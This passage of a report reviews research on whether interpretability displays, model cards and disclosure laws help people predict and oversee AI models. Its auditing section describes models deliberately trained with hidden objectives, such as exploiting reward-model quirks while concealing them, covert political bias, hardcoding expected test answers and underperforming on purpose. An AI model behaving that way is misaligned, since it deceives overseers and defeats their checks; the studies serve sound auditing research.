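Interaction helped in these two studies but not with Microsoft's and Google's dashboards, probably because the successful users were looking for something in particular. Dashboard users were shown every available chart and control and had to decide what to do with them. One of the data scientists in the 2020 study said, "If I go in without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate" the tool's output. The warning in the study by Adebayo and colleagues gave people a hypothesis, and the concept scores gave them a direct way to test it.

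If this is right, practitioners would do better to use a tool to check for a list of common faults than to open it and see what stands out. The list could include missing values that were filled in, duplicate categories and inputs that stand in for race. Someone who asked how the developer had handled missing ages would have known to look for a spike at 38. This method would not uncover a fault that isn't on the list, which is the kind Adebayo and colleagues worried about most.

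Developers can also design tools that require less interpretation from users. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students looked at the visual concepts that an image model relied on and marked the irrelevant ones, so that the researchers could remove them and retrain the model. The students had to recognise irrelevant concepts, such as the background of a photograph, but not interpret a score.

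Another approach is to show people where a model is already failing. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a dashboard for a model that sorts news articles by topic. The dashboard covers 6,144 features, which are patterns that researchers extract from a model's internal activity. Nobody could look through them all, so it ranks them by how often the model is wrong about the articles in which they appear. A user can look up, for example, which features are most common when the model mistakes a science story for business news.

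Five PhD students who specialise in interpretability tried it for half an hour and found the ranking helpful. But the dashboard showed only a few words around each feature. When the model and the dataset disagreed about an article's topic, the students sometimes could not tell which was wrong, and they asked to see the whole article. They also could not interpret some features.

Kerrigan and colleagues wanted to know how to improve the dashboard, so they did not count the errors the students found or compare the students with people who had no dashboard. The evidence for other new tools of this kind is similarly thin. *DECODE* (2026) presents a system that helps people work out why an automatic description of a feature is wrong, and evaluates it through case studies with three experts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends a stricter test, in which researchers measure how accurately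 and quickly people identify the cause of a model's errors with and without an explanation. It also notes that such studies are expensive, and that an explanation that makes sense to interpretability researchers may mean little to experts in the field where the model is used.

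## Whether interpretability displays help ordinary users predict a model

Ordinary users need to know how a model will behave and when to doubt it, but they don't need to debug it. Someone designing a chatbot to support bereaved people, for instance, would want to know in advance whether it will flatter them or invent facts. A display of a language model's internal activity can leave out most of the detail if it is meant for the public, since it only has to help people predict what the model will do. Such a display may therefore be useful to them even though practitioners often misread charts of fairly simple models.

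Karny and colleagues built their chart of chatbot traits to help ordinary users predict a model's behavior. Their experiment is one of the first to test such a display with people who have no technical training.

### From internal activity to a personality chart

The chart depends on persona vectors, each a list of numbers that represents a trait, such as empathy, inside a model. To make the empathy vector, Karny and colleagues had Claude write five pairs of chatbot instructions, with one instruction in each pair calling for empathy and the other for cold detachment. Claude also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing their job. The researchers then had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, respond to every combination of instruction and situation, which produced 400 replies. Another AI model rated how empathetic each reply was, and the researchers threw out replies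 that didn't match their instructions.

They then averaged the model's activations over the empathetic replies and over the cold ones, and subtracted the cold average from the empathetic one. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but in a simplified example with two, an empathetic average of (5, 6) and a cold average of (2, 2) would give a persona vector of (3, 4).

To score a new chatbot, the software reads the activations at the end of the user's instructions, before the chatbot has written anything. It then measures how far they point in the direction of the persona vector:

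s = a·b / ‖b‖

Here a is the list of activations, b is the persona vector and ‖b‖ is the vector's length. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For example, a persona vector of (3, 4) has a length of 5. If a user's instructions produce activations of (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5, which is 2. Instructions that produce (−1, −0.5) score −1, which means the chatbot should be somewhat cold.

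The software divides each score by the most extreme score the researchers could produce with instructions written for that purpose. If the highest empathy score was 4, the chart would show a score of 2 as 50% empathetic.

The researchers made vectors for eight pairs of opposite traits, including sycophantic and honest, hallucinatory and truthful, and funny and serious. The chart arranges all 16 traits in a circle, with desirable traits in a green section, harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey. A wedge extends outwards from each trait and is longer when the score is higher. Pointing at a wedge shows a short definition and the percentage.

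### What people did with the chart

Karny and colleagues recruited 80 Americans online and asked them to design an emotional-support chatbot. Participants wrote the chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show each trait. Then 42 of them saw the chart, while the other 38 saw only a list of traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to talk to their chatbot and could change its instructions.

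| | With the chart | Without the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the instructions | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot's character, out of 7 | 6.21 | 5.97 |
| Trust in the chatbot, out of 7 | 5.60 | 5.13 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. The two groups ended up with chatbots with similar personalities and felt about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet people who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and were keen to use it again.

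The experiment was fairly small, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But a rough calculation from the published averages suggests the chart led people to write at most about half an extra version each. The task also left little room for improvement, because people in both groups were already happy with their chatbots and none of the chatbots scored as toxic. Karny and colleagues suggest a harder task, or several sessions with the chart, might show a larger effect.

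The evidence that the chart raised trust is weaker than it looks. The group that would see the chart already reported slightly more trust beforehand, although that difference could easily be chance. Trust then changed by similar amounts in both groups over the session. The final survey compared the groups on four questions. If the chart affected none of the answers, and the answers were unrelated to each other, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one statistically significant difference. Even if the chart raised trust, the experiment can't show whether the chatbots deserved that trust.

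### Whether people really misjudged their chatbots

Karny and colleagues consider people's poor predictions their most interesting finding. Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. They were furthest off on seriousness, which they greatly underestimated.

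This is weaker evidence for showing people the chart than it seems, because the "correct" answers were the tool's own scores. Nobody checked whether a chatbot with a high sycophancy score went on to flatter its user. Before the experiment, the researchers had tested the scores by asking Claude to write instructions that called for a trait at levels from 1 to 5, then checking whether the scores rose with the level. The scores followed the level well for empathy and formality, but for hallucination the level explained only 34% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.34). Even a perfect result would have shown only that the scores reflected the instructions. A user who stopped checking a chatbot's facts because of a low hallucination score would be taking a real risk.

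Some of the errors may also have come from how the study measured traits and predictions. Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter instructions produced more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same. A chatbot given long instructions to be empathetic could therefore score lower than one given a single sentence, and its user would seem to have overestimated its empathy. They also acknowledge that their survey may have made people's predictions look too extreme, because it put opposite traits at the two ends of a single scale from 0 to 10.

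People's predictions about their chatbots correlated positively with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. They seem to have known which instructions would make a chatbot warmer, but not where it would score on the tool's scale, which nobody had shown them.

The experiment also can't show whether the chart improves people's predictions, because participants made predictions only before seeing it. Afterwards, the researchers asked only how well people thought they could predict. One participant's experience suggests that the chart could help. They had explicitly asked for honesty, and the chart indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritising it. "Then the bot presented false information," they wrote. To find out how often the chart helps, researchers could show it to people, ask them what the chatbot will say in a new situation, and compare their answers with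 what it does say.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

A much larger set of experiments did ask people to predict a model's outputs, although the model was far simpler. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 members of the public estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model seemed to use two facts or eight, but kept its predictions the same, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

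For each apartment in the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-part formula guessed most accurately, so showing people how a model works can help them predict it. But those who saw the eight-part formula guessed less accurately than those who saw no formula.

Predicting the model better did not help people make better decisions. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-part model without its formula. Following it more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than they were.

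The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, an unreasonable difference for a home that sleeps one or two people. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though seeing it should have made the error easier to notice. A second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, had the same result.

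Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In another experiment, they warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model. The warning improved people's estimates whether or not they saw the formula, and the formula did no significant harm to those who were warned. The harm also disappeared in an experiment where people estimated every price before being introduced to the model, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

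The warning worked partly because the researchers knew which apartments were odd. They had found the model's weakness by reading its formula and then invented an apartment to exploit it. The formula that distracted people trying to price an apartment was therefore useful for finding a flaw.

These results are a reason for caution about chatbot displays, though they don't apply directly. A chart of 16 traits contains more information than the two-part formula and doesn't let anyone calculate the chatbot's next reply. But pricing an apartment is a narrower task than designing a companion, and people might be more attentive to a chatbot they intend to keep using.

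### When an explanation makes checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from being right. When checking is too much trouble, they may overrely on the AI, which means accepting its answer when it is wrong. Many earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed fixed habits of thought. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task itself.

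Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and checking its answer always reveals the correct one. Checking then raises a person's chance of being right by 20 percentage points. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent. If it earns 50 cents, checking is worth ten cents. A person who would pay five cents to avoid the effort would check only in the second case.

The researchers tested the idea with mazes. People had to choose the right exit from four, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was usually right. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

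The highlighted path made no difference in small mazes, because people could easily solve those on their own, and no clear difference in medium-sized ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, because checking whether a line hits a wall is much easier than finding the way out.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on its wrong answers as much as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result fits the overall pattern. In another experiment, raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

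This is good evidence that explanations can help people catch mistakes. But the mazes were an ideal case, because every wrong answer came with an explanation that contained a visible error, such as a path through a wall. A chart of a chatbot's personality contains no comparable error. A user who doubts a low score for sycophancy still has to talk to the chatbot long enough to see whether it flatters them. The theory therefore predicts that the chart alone would change little, especially in an experiment where having a sycophantic chatbot had no bad consequences for the user.

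It also predicts the benefit of the warning about the odd apartment, which saved people the trouble of spotting it. It explains less well why the formula made people worse at correcting the price, since they could have ignored the formula and been no worse off, and distraction explains that better.

### Displays that people can manipulate

If ease of checking matters most, a display should help more when people can change something and immediately see the effect. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describes such a display. As the user talks with a chatbot, a panel beside the conversation shows the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage.

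The estimates come from linear probes, simple programs that learn to read one fact from a model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained them on thousands of conversations in which an AI played users of known ages, genders and backgrounds. They also trained a second set of probes to change the model's estimate. A user can click an arrow to make the chatbot treat them as, say, a man, and see how its answer changes.

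Nineteen people used an ordinary chatbot, then one with the panel, then one with the panel and controls. After six exchanges, the model's estimates of their age, gender and education matched what they had reported 78% of the time. Over whole conversations, the estimates were correct more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

The chatbot's estimate of a user could be wrong and still help that user predict its responses. One man had not mentioned his gender, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. This let him see why it was suggesting that he wear a dress, and correct the error.

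Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and after he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot planned only eight days. Three participants found that they got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. In the researchers' own earlier tests, the chatbot offered direct flights to Hawaii but said there were none after they set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

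People tended to trust the chatbot more when its picture of them was accurate, but they often trusted it less after finding stereotyped answers. One woman who got better answers as a man said, "It made me sad." These changes are closer to calibrated trust than a general rise would be, because people lost confidence after seeing a real fault.

The study is weaker evidence than these examples suggest. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. Chen and colleagues did not test whether people could predict the chatbot's next answer, nor did they count how many biases people would have found by typing "I am a woman" into an ordinary chatbot. But five participants volunteered that they preferred the controls to writing out such details, which suggests that the panel made checking easier.

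People also experiment more when a display makes it easy. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that shows which words a model's activity most resembles at each layer. Users can drag activity from one sentence into another. In one example, moving activity from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

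Sixty-one people without expertise used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular website that teaches how language models are built. Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 who used the website. The PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding. But the comparison of what the two groups learned was inconclusive, and the researchers did not claim that the tools were equally good.

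An earlier workshop suggests why exploring a model may not be enough to predict it. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used code to examine a model's activity layer by layer. One gave the model a series of pairs that began "man: woman, king: queen" and ended with "pilot". The word "steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, although the final answer was apparently "copilot". This looked like a hidden stereotype, but the student was "not sure how" to draw firm conclusions about the model's general behaviour. A display of one answer can raise a good question like this, but settling it would require examining many more answers.

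### When people become warier but act the same

Some displays make people more sceptical. *PaperTrail*, by Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), presents an interface that breaks a chatbot's answer into separate claims, matches each one to claims in the scientific papers the answer is supposed to summarise, and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. The study is a useful comparison because the researchers measured both trust and behaviour, although the interface shows nothing about the model's internal activity.

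The 26 participants were scientists and engineers at NASA who did not know the papers well. Each completed two tasks, editing a 300-word AI draft with PaperTrail in one and with ordinary source links in the other.

With PaperTrail, participants' trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they kept about as much of its text. To measure reliance, the researchers divided the number of words people added, deleted or replaced by the length of the longer version, then subtracted the result from one. They ignored minor words such as "the". Someone who replaced 30 of 150 words would score 0.8. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with source links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

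One plausible reason is that checking took time and effort. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and the researchers had suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task. Participants rated PaperTrail harder to use than the source links, and some complained about clutter. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The participants were also unpaid volunteers writing about Mars exploration for a study, so an error in the final text would have had little consequence for them.

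However, keeping the text is not always a mistake. One participant asked the chatbot questions to check its accuracy and then made no edits. They would have received the highest score for reliance, the same as someone who hadn't read the draft. Without knowing which claims in the draft were wrong, the researchers could not tell whether people should have changed more of it.

### Warnings that people cannot act on

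A developer could also simply tell users about a model's limits before they start. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their experiment on skin-lesion predictions. They randomly divided the participants into five groups, which received different introductions:

- no examples;
- two examples of confident predictions;
- two examples of unconfident predictions;
- one example of each;
- one example of each, with a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

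People who saw the demonstration took it in, scoring 3.99 out of 5 on questions designed to check this, compared with 3.40 for everyone else. But the demonstration had no reliable effect on their general trust in the system once the researchers accounted for prior differences, such as how readily people trusted AI. Its effect on how they rated individual predictions was small and inconsistent. It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident.

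This makes sense if people couldn't use the warning. Someone who knows that a model is fragile still can't tell which of its next 15 predictions is wrong. A member of the public can't check a melanoma diagnosis by looking more closely at the photograph, and the researchers never revealed the true diagnoses. That may also be why people's ratings did not become better calibrated with practice.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that how well people's trust matched the model's performance depended more on the cases they saw than on the introduction they received beforehand. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the model was more accurate on some sets than others. The choice of set explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, while the introduction explained only another 3%.

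The 31% probably overstates how much people noticed. If everyone rated the model 70 whatever they saw, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contained 50% would be off by 20 points. The choice of set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. People may have responded to the cases a little, but this is weak evidence that experience taught them when to trust the model.

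### The cost of checking outside the laboratory

The theory that people catch mistakes when checking takes little effort fits most of these results, but it could be made to fit almost any result. Only the maze experiments were designed to vary that effort, so for the other studies a supporter could decide afterwards that checking must have been easy wherever people caught mistakes. A fairer test would give everyone the same personality chart and give half of them a button that runs their chatbot through ten situations likely to invite flattery. If people with the button were no better at predicting their chatbot's behaviour or correcting its instructions, that would be evidence against the theory.

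In everyday use, checking an answer usually takes more effort than clicking a button. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, 31.9% of the answers that users could have checked referred to an outside authority, such as research or experts. Only 1.33% included a web address. The records may not preserve every link that users saw, but most people who wanted to check an answer probably had to find the evidence themselves.

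## What it takes to turn disclosure into oversight

Most people who use an AI system will never check it, so someone else may have to check it for them. Some supporters of disclosure hope expert auditors will do this. Others want documents that are easier to use, or laws that require the information to go to someone who can make the developer act.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

In the 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and co-authors tested expert auditors by giving them a language model with a fault that only the researchers knew about. The researchers had taught the model to exploit the supposed quirks of reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The researchers then trained the model to conceal this objective and asked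 four teams to find out what was wrong.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those three could study the model's internal activity and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read its replies.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which pick out patterns in a model's internal activity, along with unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Because they had all three methods, the exercise can't show how much interpretability contributed. The training data may well have been enough, since it included documents describing the graders' quirks, and a team that found those documents had most of the answer.

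The fourth team could also have failed through bad luck, since only one team had such limited access. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise in which auditors who could only chat with models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming. Someone reading a system card has, at best, the fourth team's access plus whatever the developer chose to write down.

### When investigators don't use the evidence

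Auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used AI agents, which start afresh each time, as investigators. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using a more effective method on half of them.

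The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| What the investigator had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
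| Summaries of conversations held by another AI auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Special ways of prompting, which the investigator had to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same ways of prompting, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

One special prompting method drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text, which can reveal things it hides when acting as an assistant. Investigators who had to operate this tool themselves ignored it in two-thirds of runs. When a second model wrote varied prompts and gave the investigators the results, the success rate was 58%, the highest of any tool.

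Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three or four percentage points.

One of the models was biased against AI regulation but showed it only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government and led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 when a second model wrote its prompts, without access to the biased model's internal activity.

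Sheshadri and colleagues also found cases where a tool supplied good evidence but the investigator failed to make good use of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving the model an impossible problem. Another model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

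Tools could also distract the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and it missed behaviours it would normally have found. The honesty tool made models report faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

Although AI agents are not people, the agents in *AuditBench* made a mistake similar to that of the data scientists who saw a spike at age 38 and did not question it. In both cases the evidence was available, but the investigator had to think of the right explanation. The tools that helped the agents most did some of the investigation for them, while most of the others gave them more to interpret.

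The success rates are also higher than they would be if wrong guesses were penalized. A developer would soon stop listening to a human auditor who made ten accusations, nine of them false.

Running more audits might help less than the average success rate suggests. On the hardest models, that average was 22.2%. If every run had an independent 22.2% chance of success, ten runs would find the fault about 92% of the time. But an investigator that always found three of the 14 behaviours and never found the other 11 would have almost the same average, and repeating its audits would find nothing new. The real results lie between these two cases. With chat alone, the investigator noticed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17.

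A more capable investigator would probably do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what tools reveal and what agents use may narrow. But they planted each fault through narrow training, which may make these faults easier to find than ones that develop by accident.

Anthropic used an AI investigator for its Mythos 5.1 card, but readers can't tell how reassuring the findings are without knowing how often the investigator misses faults. Anthropic could measure this by running it on models with planted faults and publishing the share it finds.

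### What Evaluation Cards add to a score

Readers who aren't auditors might do better with clearer documents. *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, describes a website that collects published test results and adds four checks to them.

| Check | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the tester published the basic settings needed to repeat the test |
| Completeness | How much documentation exists for the benchmark, such as its purpose and known limits |
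| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different testers or set-ups disagree, and which settings differed |

The site also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, someone might read that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", which is the name of a whole family of tests. The site shows that the score is for accuracy on one of them, MATH-500, in a collection run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

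Readers can choose between two versions of the same record. The research version lists missing settings by name, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The summary version, for officials and other non-specialists, might read, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

By the time of publication, the site covered 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. Of the scores it checked, 96.5% were missing at least one basic setting. The team also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders had published 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

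This is useful evidence about the state of reporting, but if nearly every score carries the same warning, the warning can't help a buyer choose between two models. It may pressure developers, who could remove it from their results by publishing a few settings. The site gives no grades or pass marks, so buyers must decide for themselves how much a missing setting matters.

The comparability check can also raise false alarms, because it flags gaps of more than 5% between testers' scores, whatever the size of the test. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Two testers using identical settings would get scores more than five points apart about 40% of the time by chance. With 2,000 questions, this would almost never happen.

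Nobody has yet tested whether readers make better decisions with the site. The team interviewed 12 people, including engineers, professional evaluators and policy specialists, and their reactions were generally positive. One said it was "huge" how much time the cards saved. But the same interviews helped shape the design, so the positive reactions aren't surprising. A good test would ask participants to choose between two models, show the four checks to half the participants, and count how many in each group pick the model that works better for their task.

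### AI systems that write model cards

Many developers leave sections of their model cards blank, and an AI system could fill them in within minutes. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) presents one that works in two steps. For each piece of information, it first searches the model's research paper and web page, rewording its question for up to ten rounds if the answer is incomplete. It then fills any remaining gaps with information from the cards of similar models.

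The system never borrows facts such as the developer's name, but it can borrow intended uses and limitations. This is risky because similar models can have very different faults, while a blank section at least shows readers that information is missing. For instance, if the card for the first version of Jigsaw's toxicity program had borrowed its limitations from the card for the fifth, it might have left out the bias users most needed to know about.

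Six data science students, working in two groups, rated cards prepared by trained annotators, by the system, and by two other automated methods. Both groups gave the annotators' model cards the highest average score on all five qualities, including accuracy and usefulness. The system's cards usually came second. The researchers also had two AI models judge the cards, and one ranked the annotators' model cards last of the four on every quality. A company that used AI both to write its cards and to check them might therefore replace better cards with worse ones and record the change as an improvement.

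*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten language models write model cards from research papers. The best one rarely made unsupported claims, according to AI judges, but it left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards. Giving it extra sources made almost no difference, so it probably failed to pick out information it already had. GPT-5 Mini wrote cards with the second-highest quality score but filled in only 22% of the fields. Across all ten models, abstract fields such as ethical considerations were the most likely to be missing.

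These percentages are rough, because AI models also wrote and edited the reference cards, and people checked only a sample for quality. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating AI-written cards as drafts that a person must check. Checking for omissions is harder than checking what is on the page, because the person has to know what the card should have contained.

AI systems that write model cards also can't report results that nobody has measured. If a developer never tested a smile detector on older men, the card can't include its error rate for that group. And a developer who has an AI system write the card loses the chance to notice problems while writing it.

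AI systems could also summarise long system cards for readers, but the investigators who had Petri's summaries did slightly worse than those without summaries.

### A card that specialists said they could use

OpenAI (2026) published a model card on 16 November for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Websites already compare uploaded pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this can't identify new ones. The classifier estimates whether an image shows abuse even if nobody has catalogued it. Approved organisations can use it for free.

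Specialists had been asking for such a card for months. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) wrote in April, in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, that safety teams usually could not find out how a classifier worked. Some developers train their classifiers on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a program that detects nudity with one that estimates age, which can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden. Teams also did not know how often a product missed AI-generated images, or whether it worked on video. According to François and colleagues, teams therefore chose the wrong settings, put human reviewers in the wrong places, and sometimes gave up on the tools.

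Two articles explain what specialists can do with OpenAI's model card. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, co-wrote *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, published *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

| Information in the card | Decision it can inform |
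|---|---|
| How many abusive images the classifier finds, and how many of its flags are right | How suspicious an image must look before the classifier flags it |
| Why results on real uploads differ from results in tests | How many human reviewers to employ |
| Detection rates by age, race and sex | Where to add other safeguards |
| A statement that OpenAI has not tested it on video | Whether to rely on it for video |

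A classifier's flags can be far less reliable on real uploads than in tests. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, it flags 901 images, 900 of them abusive. A website then receives ten million images, 100 of them abusive. The classifier flags 90 of those and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A website that planned its staffing from the test result would have far too few reviewers.

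OpenAI also estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A team that had been reviewing 1,000 flagged images a day would review about 520, and would spend less time on images that turn out to be harmless.

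Results from early users are harder to compare. One company's reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new abuse images, while another company reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The first figure excludes lower-confidence flags, and the second depends on that company's rules for banning people.

Most troublingly, the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images in which the child was tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that these children may be less protected if the test images are representative of real ones.

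A safety team can't fix this by retraining the classifier. It could lower the threshold for flagging an image, which would catch more abuse but also send reviewers more harmless images. It could also add a second detection tool, but no other provider publishes a card, so the team would not know whether that tool had the same weakness. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that OpenAI should investigate the cause and demonstrate improvement. They cite research in which greater transparency about other image-recognition systems led to less racial bias.

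This card comes close to targeted transparency. To get the classifier, an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American body that receives such reports. The card's readers therefore have a decision to make and staff to carry it out, which is rarely true of someone browsing Hugging Face.

But specialists have said only that the figures are useful. Neither Tech Policy Press article gives an example of a team that changed a threshold or hired reviewers because of the card, and both came out within eight days of its release. The writers are also not entirely independent. They had campaigned for such cards, and ROOST, whose founding president co-wrote both articles, worked with OpenAI on the launch.

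Other developers may not follow OpenAI's example. There are fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, so their makers feel little pressure from competitors. François and colleagues describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to be the first to publish imperfect results with nothing to compare them to. Companies also worry about criticism, lawsuits and helping offenders evade detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that website operators who know their classifier's weak spots can cover them with other safeguards. ROOST applies some gentle pressure by having its software display a model card for every outside tool it supports, even if all the fields are empty.

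Outsiders also can't easily check OpenAI's figures, because possessing the test images is a crime in most places. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body, such as the National Center, keep a secure set of verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive results in a standard format, without seeing the images. Buyers could then compare products without relying on developers' own results. A regulator might have to make such testing compulsory, since the developers with the worst classifiers would have the least reason to volunteer.

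### What the law requires, and who can act on it

OpenAI published the child-safety card by choice. The European Union and California have made some disclosure about AI compulsory.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their makers must give every organisation that uses one instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. These instructions resemble a model card, except that the maker has to deliver them to the customer. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the person overseeing one can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it.

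The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. Developers must document how they built and tested a model, and give companies that build on it the information they need to understand what it can and can't do. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form that covers details such as a model's design, training data and energy use. The code encourages developers to consider publishing this information but does not require it.

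California's SB 53 requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a report with each new model, stating its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks.

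| Rule | Who receives the information | What can happen next | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | They can overrule or stop the system; national authorities can order the maker to correct or withdraw it | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
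| AI Act, general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, on request, and companies building on the model | The Commission can fine the developer, demand changes, or restrict or withdraw the model | Duties on new models since August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The public; the state's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |

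Under the Commission's proposed timetable, an employer buying recruitment software in December 2026 would not yet have a right to Article 13's instructions. Once the rule applies, regulators could ask buyers how often the instructions have led them to refuse a system or demand a change. American officials lacked that evidence when they dropped model cards for hospital software.

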